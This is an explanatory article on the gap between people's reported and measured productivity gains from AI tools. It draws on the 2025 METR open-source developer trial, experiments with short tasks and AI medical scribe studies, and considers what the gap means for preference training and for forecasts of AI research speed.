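# The gap between how much AI seems to help and how much it measurably helps, and what it means for training and forecasting

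## What is compared: reported and measured speedups

Employers and researchers often ask people who work with AI assistants (programs that write text or code on request) how much time the tools save them. Another way to find out is to time similar work with and without AI. The two answers can differ a lot. In one 2025 trial, programmers took longer when they could use AI but afterwards believed it had made them faster. The difference matters outside the workplace too, because AI companies train models partly on people's judgements of what helped them, and forecasters use workers' estimates to predict how fast AI will advance.

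Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in 90 minutes with an AI assistant, and a manager asks how much time the assistant saved. The programmer knows roughly how long the fix took, but the answer also depends on how long it would have taken without the assistant, which nobody observed. If the programmer guesses two hours, the estimated saving is 30 minutes, or a quarter of the time. But if the true figure was 80 minutes, the assistant added ten minutes. Repeating the job without AI would not reveal the true figure, because the programmer would already know where the bug is.

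The missing number is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI. Much of the research on it comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In its report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) cautioned that there are reasons to be sceptical of people's answers to counterfactual questions, including those about AI and productivity.

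### How a trial estimates the missing time

A randomised trial estimates the counterfactual as an average over many tasks, not for any single task. For each task on a list, the researchers flip a coin to decide whether the worker may use AI, then record how long the task takes. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on difficulty, the two groups should have a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, with chance differences that matter less as the groups grow. The mean time for the tasks done without AI then estimates how long the other tasks would have taken, on average, without AI.

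Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed this plan with programmers on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Each developer listed real bugs and feature requests from a project they already worked on, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none, so the trial measured the effect of access to AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it.

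If the developers had written their lists after the coin flip, they could have picked different work for each group. Counting output instead of time would have caused a different problem, because AI can increase the number of lines of code by making the code wordier, or the number of submitted changes by splitting one change into several, without anyone getting more done.

With a few hundred tasks, one pile can still end up harder than the other by chance. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a forecast that the developers made before the coin flip, of how long each task would take without AI. They fitted the equation

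log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast, and ε is the leftover noise. The coefficient β compares tasks that looked equally hard in advance. Raising e to the power β and subtracting one turns it back into a percentage change in time.

Researchers can randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person works either with AI throughout or without it throughout. METR (2026), in an update on a later trial, noted that this removes some of the temptation to hold back tasks that would be painful without AI. But it also makes keen AI users more likely to stay out of the study, and it detects effects less reliably. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another design. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning,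 which means giving a trained model some further training. Participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, both from the AI company Anthropic. This design estimates how much more the newer model helps than the older one. It has no group without AI, so it cannot show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

All of these designs give an average for particular people, tasks and tools, so the programmer with the 90-minute bug could have gained a lot from AI even in a trial where the average gain was zero.

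### Forecasts, later estimates and logged times

Measured speedup is the change in completion time caused by access to AI, estimated by comparing tasks or people assigned to work with and without it. Reported speedup is what a user says that change was or will be. A forecast made before the work is a different judgement from an estimate made afterwards, and Becker and colleagues collected both, along with the completion times.

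Before the coin flip for each task, developers forecast how long it would take without AI and how long it would take using AI "to the best of your ability". They had to imagine both times. In a survey at the end of the study, they gave a single figure for all their tasks together: 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. For this estimate, they could remember one half of the comparison but still had to imagine the other, and they had to do so for weeks of work at once.

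Developers logged the active minutes they spent on each task, both before submitting the change for review and on any corrections afterwards. They did not count time spent waiting for a reviewer. These logs are also self-reports, but the researchers could check them against the length of the developers' screen recordings. Logging time doesn't require developers to imagine how long a task would have taken under other conditions, so someone can keep an accurate log and still be wrong about how AI affected the time.

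Logging time has become harder as tools have changed. Some developers in the later trial told METR that they struggled to say how long a task took when they used agents, AI programs that carry out many steps by themselves. They would start the agent and work on something unrelated until it finished, and it is not obvious which task that time should count toward.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests that one likely reason, among several, why people misjudge how long their own work took is that they confuse less effort with less time. A task can take just as long with AI but feel shorter because it is easier. Older research on time perception gives this some support, since it found that pleasantness and mental demands both affect how long people think something takes.

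Surveys of everyday work have a problem that trials mostly avoid by fixing the list of tasks. A worker asked how much AI helped last month might think of the tasks they would have done without it, or the tasks they chose to do with it. METR (2026), in a note on how workers change their tasks, treats these as two separate kinds of uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies speed or output), and the change in the value of the work as a third.

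METR (2026) used a language model to estimate, from records of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. A researcher then compared these estimates with the time people had spent. This costs less than a trial, but no one did the tasks without AI, so the time they would have taken is still a guess.

### Converting percentages and factors

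The definition of speedup that Becker and colleagues used is

S = (mean completion time with AI ÷ mean completion time without AI) − 1

If tasks with AI average 96 minutes and tasks without it average 120, the ratio is 0.8 and S is −20%. A negative value means AI saved time. Long tasks affect S more than they would affect an average of percentage changes. Suppose AI shortens a 10-minute task to 5 minutes and lengthens a 100-minute task to 110. The two percentage changes average to a 20% saving, but total time rises by about 5%.

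Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" should, strictly speaking, refer to a rate, while S is a change in time. The rate is one divided by the time ratio, so work that takes 20% less time goes 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 times as fast, and work that takes 19% more time goes 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 times as fast.

| Change in completion time | Time ratio | Speed factor | In "percent faster" |
|---|---|---|---|
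| 50% less | 0.50 | 2.00 | 100% faster |
| 33% less | 0.67 | 1.50 | 50% faster |
| 20% less | 0.80 | 1.25 | 25% faster |
| 19% more | 1.19 | 0.84 | 16% slower |
| 100% more | 2.00 | 0.50 | 50% slower |

The first and last columns are easy to mix up. If a worker says AI makes them 50% faster, an eight-hour job should take five hours and twenty minutes. A manager who mistakes this for "50% less time" will plan for four hours. Only "percent faster" can exceed 100, and it has no upper limit. A job done 300% faster still takes a quarter of the original time.

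The sign of a speedup can change meaning even within one study. In Becker and colleagues' results, −50% means that tasks took half as long with AI. When they asked outside experts to predict the outcome, they inverted the ratio, so a speedup of −50% meant that tasks took twice as long. The experts' raw answers therefore have the opposite sign from the results, and Becker and colleagues converted them before comparing the two.

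The relation between speed and time also bends in a way that people find hard to judge. *Pace yourself*, a psychology paper about drivers, gives the standard example. Over ten miles, going from 20 to 30 miles an hour saves *Pace yourself*

On a ten-mile trip, speeding up from 20 to 30 mph saves ten minutes, while going from 50 to 60 saves only two. Studies have found that drivers tend to overestimate the time they save by speeding up when they are already going fast. The same arithmetic applies to AI. On a one-hour task, doubling a worker's speed saves 30 minutes, but going from five times the normal speed to ten times saves only six.

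Averages can also mislead, because the result depends on whether the answers are expressed as speed ratios or time ratios. If one developer answers 2 in the final survey and another answers 0.5, the mean is 1.25, so the pair seem to be 25% faster. As time ratios, the same answers become 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, but now the pair seem to take 25% more time. Both calculations are correct, so a reported average can be compared with a measured one only if both were calculated from the same kind of ratio.

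The perception gap is the reported speedup minus the measured speedup, with both expressed as the percentage of completion time saved. If a group reports a 30% saving and the trial measures 10%, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the group reports 10% and the trial measures 25%, the gap is −15 points, meaning the group underrates the help. This scale compresses differences between large speedups. Someone who reports working ten times as fast but really works five times as fast is off by only 10 points (90% less time against 80%), although the reported factor is double the true one.

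Few studies allow this subtraction. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one, the trial by Becker and colleagues, that had collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure.

### Two uses of reports

One use is in training, where AI companies show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better, or record which answers users rate highly. The company trains a reward model on these records, called preference data, to predict which answers people will approve of and to score new answers. It then trains a language model, the kind of system behind AI assistants, to write answers that score higher. The preference data reflects felt helpfulness, meaning how helpful an answer seems when someone judges it. For example, someone may pick the more convincing of two bug fixes without having run either.

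Reports are also used to estimate the AI research speedup, which is how many times faster AI research as a whole progresses with AI than without it. METR calls developer productivity an important input to this, and asking staff is an easy way to gauge it. Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report that METR (2026) reviewed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew partly on employee surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A worker's own speedup is only a proxy for the research speedup, which also depends on how a company organises its work and on what AI systems do without a person.

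In both training and forecasting, whether a report of AI's help is good enough evidence depends on how it is used. Choosing between two assistants only requires ranking them correctly. A user who overestimates each one's savings by 20 points will still pick the better one, but a user may pick the worse one if it feels more helpful. Tracking a trend requires the error to stay about the same from year to year, which is a strong assumption while the tools are changing quickly. Using the reported number as an input to a forecast requires that number to be close to the truth.

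## The 2025 trial in which programmers were slower and felt faster

In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in a trial by Becker and colleagues, some with AI and some without. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by about a quarter, and afterwards they believed it had saved them a fifth. But the tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

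### The developers and their tasks

All 16 developers worked on established open-source projects, including the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn and a compiler for the Haskell programming language. The average project was ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the projects generally set strict standards for new code. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average.

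The developers first listed tasks they already wanted to do, and a coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one. Becker and colleagues asked them to break longer jobs into pieces of two hours or less, and the average task took two hours. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

When AI was not allowed, developers could use search engines, but not chatbots or autocomplete that runs on a language model. When AI was allowed, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. Becker and colleagues paid for subscriptions and trained everyone in the basics. Developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Anthropic models that were at or near the frontier at the time. Using AI was always optional, and in about 16% of the AI-allowed recordings that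 the researchers analysed, the developer didn't prompt a model.

Developers earned $150 an hour for both kinds of task. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each finished task because it might have led developers to rush or to split their work into smaller pieces. Hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry, but that should affect both kinds of task equally.

### Forecasts, estimates and results

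Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. These experts knew how the trial worked, which projects were in it and how much experience the developers had with AI tools. They could earn up to $50, or $100 in some cases, for an accurate answer.

| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' predictions | 39% less |
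| Machine-learning experts' predictions | 38% less |
| Developers' forecasts before the coin flip | 24% less |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, these averages mean that developers expected to take 76 minutes with it, later believed they had taken 80, and actually took 119. The gap between the 20% saving they reported and the 19% slowdown measured in the trial was 39 percentage points.

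The outside experts did none of the tasks, and they were further off than the developers, so the experience of working with AI can't be the only source of the error. Perhaps everyone started with similarly high expectations, and weeks of work did little to correct those of the developers. The developers' estimate of the speedup fell by only four points between the forecasts and the final survey.

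The size of the measured slowdown is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from 2% more time to 39% more. The small sample is a fair objection, because 246 tasks from 16 people are weaker evidence about developers in general than 246 tasks from 246 people would be. Becker and colleagues calculated the interval in several ways, and most gave similar answers, but one that repeatedly resampled both the developers and their tasks gave a somewhat wider range. Since the main interval comes within two percentage points of zero, the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is not overwhelming.

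The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down, as METR (2025) pointed out in a note on how it presented the trial. Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the developers' final estimate would still be 22 points too favourable. For this reason, METR considered building its main chart around the overestimate, but it chose the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and didn't want to play down a result that fit poorly with its own earlier work on AI capabilities.

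Individual results are too noisy to be very informative. About three-quarters of the developers appeared to be slower with AI, but they averaged only 15 tasks each. Ruby (2025), a participant, writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the researchers' figures for him ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup.

### Why the raw difference was 34%

Dividing the average time for AI-allowed tasks by the average for the others gives a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues used the lower figure because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the coin flips, developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the rest 106 minutes. A difference of that size could easily arise by luck, but it still makes the 34% figure too high.

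The AI-allowed tasks looked about 9% longer to begin with. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 roughly corrects for this and reduces the slowdown from 34% to about 23%. The regression made a similar adjustment for each task. It also used the logarithms of the times, so a few very long tasks had less influence on the result.

The statistician Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objected to this reliance on modelling. Trials usually assume that the outcome for one task doesn't depend on whether other tasks got the treatment, and Recht argued that this assumption fails here. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so someone might learn a trick from the AI and use it on a later no-AI task, or start one task tired from another.

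The direction of the result doesn't depend on the regression, though, because the plain ratio shows an even larger slowdown, and three other versions of the regression also show one. None of these calculations can remove an effect of one task on the next. Developers chose the order of their work after the coin flips, so they could have saved their no-AI tasks for the hours when they had the most energy. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues couldn't rule it out.

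### The developers' mistake about time without AI

Developers logged their own completion times, so Becker and colleagues also calculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings. They got 25%, compared with 24% from the logs for the same tasks, so careless logging doesn't explain the slowdown.

Developers therefore misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. If a job needed 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who remembered the 119 minutes correctly and still believed AI had saved 20% must have thought the job would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. Developers also estimated the saving from memory, in exit interviews held between one day and about six weeks after they finished their last task.

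The developers were much better at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. They also had some sense of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where developers forecast a time saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. The forecasts could therefore have helped someone choose which tasks to hand to an AI, even though they were wrong about how much time it would save.

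### How the developers spent their time

The slowdown surprised the researchers too. Lead author Joel Becker told Patrick McKenzie, in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, that the early data seemed "kind of unbelievable", so the team watched many hours of recordings to check for problems with the experiment. He saw developers using the tools in broadly sensible ways.

The team also labelled 143 hours of video, noting what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. After removing recordings with technical faults, cheating or a large mismatch with the logged time, they were left with 84 hours from 74 tasks.

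With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Waiting took about 4% of their time on AI-allowed tasks, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%. They were also idle somewhat more often, with nothing happening on the screen.

Ruby said that while a prompt was running, he would look at Facebook or X and keep looking well after the AI had finished. He said he did this much less during the trial, when he was more conscientious, so it may account for more lost time in ordinary work than in the experiment. He later found a setting in Cursor that rings a bell when the AI is done.

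These percentages are only a rough guide to the whole trial. The researchers labelled shorter recordings first, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review.

### Twenty possible explanations

In the first version of the paper, Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, using the recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They later added that keen AI users may have been less willing to join the trial, and classed this reason as unclear.

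| Evidence | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Supports it (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with the code; large, complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (9) | Overuse of AI because of the study; an unusual mix of tasks; AI making tasks grow; the order of the tasks; trading speed for ease; poorer first submissions; weak skill with AI tools; slow AI responses; not getting the best out of the models |
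| Against it (6) | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished tasks; faulty time measure; choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Becker and colleagues called this analysis speculative, because the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately. But the five they found support for are consistent with one another.

Over-optimism belongs on the list because developers could choose whether to use AI. Had they noticed that it was wasting their time, they could have stopped using it before it slowed them down much, but if they didn't notice, they had no reason to stop. On this account, the perception gap helped cause the slowdown.

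AI had less to add when developers already knew the code. In the second half of the trial, Becker and colleagues had developers rate their experience with each kind of task. The slowdown was larger on familiar tasks and on tasks that developers could do without looking things up. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code changes, thought that AI had saved three hours. That figure is a guess at how much longer the work would have taken without AI, but the ratings also suggest that AI helps less on familiar work, and developers gave them before the coin flip.

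The AI had trouble for the opposite reason, because the projects were huge and full of unwritten rules. Developers complained that it edited the wrong place or changed unrelated code. One explained that an odd-looking line had to stay because of an old compatibility problem, which the model had no information about.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and did the work by hand.

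METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at this unreliability more directly. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to complete without human help. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests for those tasks 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that the project could have accepted without changes. They lacked adequate tests or documentation, broke formatting rules or were hard to maintain, and most had several of these problems.

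METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a submission up to standard. The human developers had taken about 78 minutes to do these tasks from scratch, so on these numbers alone the agent would still save time. But the reviewers who made the estimates didn't maintain the projects, and they could see the finished human version, which a developer starting the task couldn't. The estimates are too rough to settle whether the agent would have saved time in practice, but they do suggest why AI could seem more useful than it was. Code that passes its tests looks nearly finished, yet METR estimated that even passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do a whole task.

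### Trading speed for ease

Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues thought that so many people were unlikely to continue just because they had misjudged their speed, and that they must have been getting something else of value from Cursor.

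This could explain why developers chose a slower tool, but not why they thought it was faster. Developers who knowingly gave up speed for comfort would have said in the final survey that AI had slowed them down. Instead, developers said it had sped them up, so at least some of them must not have realized they were slower, perhaps because easier work also seemed shorter.

### Too little practice with Cursor

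More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, suggested on his blog that they were slower because they were still learning to use it. On this view, the trial measured how much learning a new tool slows developers down, and they would have seen a benefit once they had learned it.

Nate Rush, who co-authored the trial's paper, replied that several earlier studies had found speedups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than the trial's participants did. More than 90% of the participants had also used language models before, and outside reviewers had considered prompting the main skill. Rush added that it is hard to choose a fair baseline, because developers who have relied on AI for years may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if it hadn't improved.

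The trial's data give little support to the idea that developers were slower because they were still learning the tool. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference, and developers didn't clearly improve over their first 50 hours with the tool. The new editor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown either, because developers who used similar editors whether or not AI was allowed still took 24% longer with AI.

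The trial leaves open what happens after hundreds of hours of practice, as Rush agreed, because only two of its developers were known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours. At first the paper counted only one, who was about 25% faster with AI. That seemed to favour Willison, and readers took it as a sign that practice helps. After the paper came out, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and adding his tasks to the group brought its speedup down to roughly zero, as Becker and colleagues explain in a footnote to the revised paper.

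### Using AI too much

People who know they are in a study of AI may use it more than they normally would. Several developers said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive.

At the end of the trial, developers said whether they had used AI normally, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. If overuse had caused the slowdown, the slowdown should have been concentrated in the last two groups. Becker and colleagues report this inconsistently, saying in one place that the slowdown was similar across all three groups and in another that it was greater in the last two. Overuse could therefore account for part of the result.

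Using AI too much because of the study would be a less convincing explanation of the developers' beliefs. Developers who knew they were doing this had a good reason to give a lower estimate of AI's benefits at the end.

### Which tasks and projects were in the trial

Developers could leave work off their lists, and Ruby admitted to doing this. He didn't submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects because small, well-defined tasks seemed a better fit for the study. He thought AI might have sped up some of the work he left out more than the tasks he submitted.

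Keeping tasks off the list makes the trial a poor guide to AI's effect on all of a developer's work, but it doesn't bias the comparison between tasks on the list. It could still affect the perception gap. The survey asked only about tasks in the experiment, but a developer who had just used AI for a big project outside it might have had that project in mind when answering.

Developers also failed to complete 13 listed tasks that they had committed to, split almost evenly between the two groups, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because they turned out to be too hard. When Becker and colleagues looked only at developers who had completed everything they committed to, they still found a 21% slowdown. They also reviewed the dropped tasks and saw no sign that developers had dropped them because of the ban on AI.

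The slowdown may also have occurred because developers did more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast, although the difference could be chance and more code isn't necessarily better. But developers who said AI had made their tasks grow were slowed down less than the others, when they should have been slowed down more if bigger tasks were the cause.

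Critics are right that the projects were unusual, and Becker himself told McKenzie that the setting was "extremely weird". Most programmers don't work on million-line projects they have known for five years. Becker and colleagues thought AI could well save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Ruby didn't think "open-source developer" described him well, since he works on the code behind the discussion site LessWrong, not on a library that thousands of other programmers depend on.

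All this limits how far the 19% figure applies to other programmers, but it's less clear that it limits the finding about self-reports. These developers knew their projects unusually well, and they had written down forecasts and logged their hours, so they should have been better able than most people to judge whether AI was helping. METR expected the gap between perceived and measured speed to appear in more settings than the slowdown, though one trial can't establish that.

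### A result about early-2025 tools

Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke praised the trial for using the latest models when many studies of AI still relied on older ones. But coding agents were new, and Cursor's had been available for only a few months.

Ruby noticed almost immediately that newer models were better, and by the time the paper came out in July, they could do far more with less guidance. He could believe that AI had slowed him down in February but found it much harder to believe that it still did, though he accepted that the trial gave him a reason to trust this impression less. He thought anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. In February 2026, METR said that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but a second trial could not show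 by how much because people were reluctant to work without AI.

So the trial can't show whether AI slows down experienced programmers in late 2026, or provide a standard correction for their estimates. Becker told McKenzie that he would call self-reports unreliable, but that the experiment was too small to show that they are always too optimistic. If developers using newer tools report a 50% saving, subtracting 39 points from it would only produce another guess.

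## Other controlled studies: short tasks, medical notes and an early coding trial

The 16 programmers in the trial by Becker and colleagues worked on huge projects they had known for years, so perhaps only people in that position overestimate how much AI helps them. Other researchers have since compared expectations with measured times for ordinary adults doing small tasks, and have timed doctors who use AI to write up appointments. In an older coding trial, programmers seem to have made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much AI helped.

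### Tasks that take a minute or two

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with measured times on 24 tasks that people can finish in under five minutes without help. Half were easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, and the other half were harder versions, such as adding seven numbers or naming five medallists.

In the main experiment, 600 people read the tasks and forecast how long they would take, both alone and with AI help. Another sample of 1,001 people did four tasks each. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a chat window running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took. The researchers used separate samples because people who had already thought about a task might do it faster, but 307 people ended up in both.

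The forecasters expected AI to cut the average time from 97.1 seconds to 41.4. Yu and colleagues call this a 58% cut, though these averages give 57%. The people who did the tasks took 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 seconds with AI, a saving of 8% that may be due to chance. The perception gap is a little under 50 percentage points. This is a difference between the averages of two samples, so it doesn't show how wrong any one person was.

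Participants also forecast or rated how demanding each task was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages below come from a statistical model that combined both samples, so the forecast times differ slightly from those above.

| | Alone | With AI | Expected or actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
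| Forecast effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Effort reported after the task | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People were nearly right about how long they would take alone, but with AI they took twice as long as the forecasters expected.

The 8% saving is a poor measure of how useful GPT-4o is, because it depends on the mix of tasks. AI saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review but added 41 seconds when people had to name the colour made by mixing six others. On the easy tasks as a whole, people took ten seconds longer with AI. Much of the time went on typing prompts, which took an average of 49 seconds across all the tasks.

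People in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, even to add 27 and 56. This requirement makes AI look slower than it would if people could ignore it when it didn't help, as the developers could in Becker and colleagues' trial. But requiring AI on trivial tasks is less artificial than it sounds. When Yu and colleagues let 498 other people choose whether to use AI, those people used it on 38% of the easy tasks, though the forecasters had said they would want it for only 20%. When asked for another word for "enjoy", 54% used AI, though almost none of the forecasters had said they would.

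*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* describes a smaller experiment of the same kind, with 401 forecasters and 836 people who did the tasks. The researchers publicly registered their plan before collecting data. Forecasters expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. Their forecasts for working alone were off by less than three seconds on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than forecast. Overall, people took about as long with AI as without it, though AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

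Forecasts were especially far off for one logic problem. Forecasters thought AI would save them more than two minutes, but the people who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who didn't. GPT-4o gave long, technical answers to this problem, and one participant told it that things were "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for simpler terms.

### Whether the two papers are separate evidence

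The same seven researchers wrote both papers. For both, they worked under the same ethics protocol, recruited people through the same website, chose tasks from the same classification of AI uses and gave participants the same model. Neither paper cites the other or explains whether any participants or data appear in both.

At least some of the data must differ, because the smaller experiment included a logic problem that the larger one did not, and asked for ten medallists instead of five. But a repeat by the same team with nearly the same method would share any weakness in that method. For example, people in both experiments worked for a survey website with little personal stake in the answers, and might have used AI differently in their own jobs. The two papers are best counted as one finding obtained twice.

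### Help from another person

To check whether people overestimate any kind of help, the researchers asked some forecasters in both experiments about help from another participant instead of AI. They described this participant as highly intelligent, because people probably assume that an AI is competent too.

Forecasters expected the human helper to save them much less time than AI. In the larger experiment, they thought a person would save them about 11 seconds per task, compared with 56 for AI. In the smaller one, the figures were 17 and 69 seconds. A general belief that help saves time therefore can't explain why they expected so much from AI.

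But nobody did the tasks with a human helper, so the researchers don't know whether those forecasts were accurate. The smaller study's abstract overstates the result in claiming that the same bias did not appear when people imagined human help. People may have been just as wrong about the human helper, or wrong in the other direction. It's also reasonable to expect an AI to draft a paragraph faster than a clever stranger, so a larger forecast for AI isn't a mistake in itself.

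### Does easier work seem shorter?

The suggestion that people confuse less effort with less time comes from the smaller study. Someone who hasn't been watching the clock has to judge how long a task took from other cues, such as how hard it was. People who make this mistake may then use AI more often, which gives them fewer chances to find out how long the work takes without it.

Some results fit this account. In both experiments, people assigned AI found the work less demanding, although it took them about as long. In the smaller experiment, the correlation between time and effort was only 0.26, so anyone who judges time by effort will often be wrong. People who said they disliked hard thinking also forecast larger time savings from AI.

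But neither experiment tested the explanation directly, because nobody finished a task and then estimated how long it had taken. All the time estimates were forecasts by people who had not yet felt whether the work was easy. For the explanation to apply to them, they would have had to imagine the ease and shorten their forecasts because of it.

The forecasts in the larger experiment make it doubtful that people were converting effort into time. They expected working alone to be clearly more demanding than it was. If they had been converting effort into time, they should also have expected it to take clearly longer than it did, but their forecasts were only about five seconds too high, which may be chance. They also judged the effort of working with AI correctly but forecast only half the time it took.

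Yu and colleagues suggest separate causes for the errors about effort and time. They think that people expect unaided work to be harder than it is, and that they don't have a clear idea of what working with AI involves. Someone who pictures the answer appearing on the screen, but not the typing before it or the reading after it, will expect the job to be very quick. This seems to explain the forecasts better than effort does, because people spent nearly all their time with AI typing and reading.

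Forgetting to count the wait for an answer can't explain much of the error, because GPT-4o replied in 2.9 seconds on average in the smaller study, while the forecasts were off by almost a minute. Waiting could matter more with coding agents, which can run for many minutes. Enthusiasm for AI is also an unlikely cause, since people's attitudes towards AI didn't predict how much time they expected it to save. In the smaller study, how often they used AI didn't predict this either. A belief that AI is fast could still be responsible if enthusiasts and sceptics share it. The outside experts in Becker and colleagues' trial also expected large savings without having done any of the work.

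If people only lack a clear idea of what working with AI is like, practice should improve their judgement. Yu and colleagues tested this in a third experiment with 592 people. Some first did two tasks with AI, some did two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

Practice with AI seemed to make people's judgement worse. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, against 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less strongly, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, that working alone was faster, although on average it was. Their beliefs about effort didn't clearly change, which doesn't fit well with the idea that how easy a task feels shapes how long people think it takes. But some people may have kept using AI out of habit (one explained, "I used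 AI because it was there"), and two tasks is very little practice.

The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial misjudged the time without AI, whereas Yu and colleagues' forecasters got that about right but badly misjudged the time with AI. Effort could still explain the programmers' mistake, even if it doesn't explain the forecasts. To test this, researchers would need to make a task feel easier without making it shorter, then ask people how long it took.

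### AI note-taking for doctors

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Medical record systems log how long doctors spend on notes, so researchers can time the work without relying on anyone's memory.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months from November 2024, one group had Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, another had the Nabla scribe, and a control group worked as usual. The last three rows of the table show differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

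| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which doctors used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Logged time per note | 1.7% less (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | 9.5% less (17.2% less to 1.8% less) |
| Task load, from 0 to 400 | 39.9 lower (71.9 lower to 7.9 lower) | 31.7 lower (63.8 lower to 0.4 higher) |
| Work exhaustion, from 0 to 4 | 0.32 lower (0.55 lower to 0.08 lower) | 0.23 lower (0.46 lower to 0.01 higher) |

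Doctors with DAX Copilot reported about as much relief as doctors with Nabla, but the logs show no clear time saving for the DAX Copilot group. This suggests that a scribe can make work feel easier without saving much time. However, the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so their hopes for it may have influenced their answers. Lukac and colleagues wanted larger trials to confirm the survey results.

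These results don't show a perception gap, because the outcomes Lukac and colleagues list don't include an estimate of time saved, and feeling less exhausted doesn't mean a doctor has misjudged the time.

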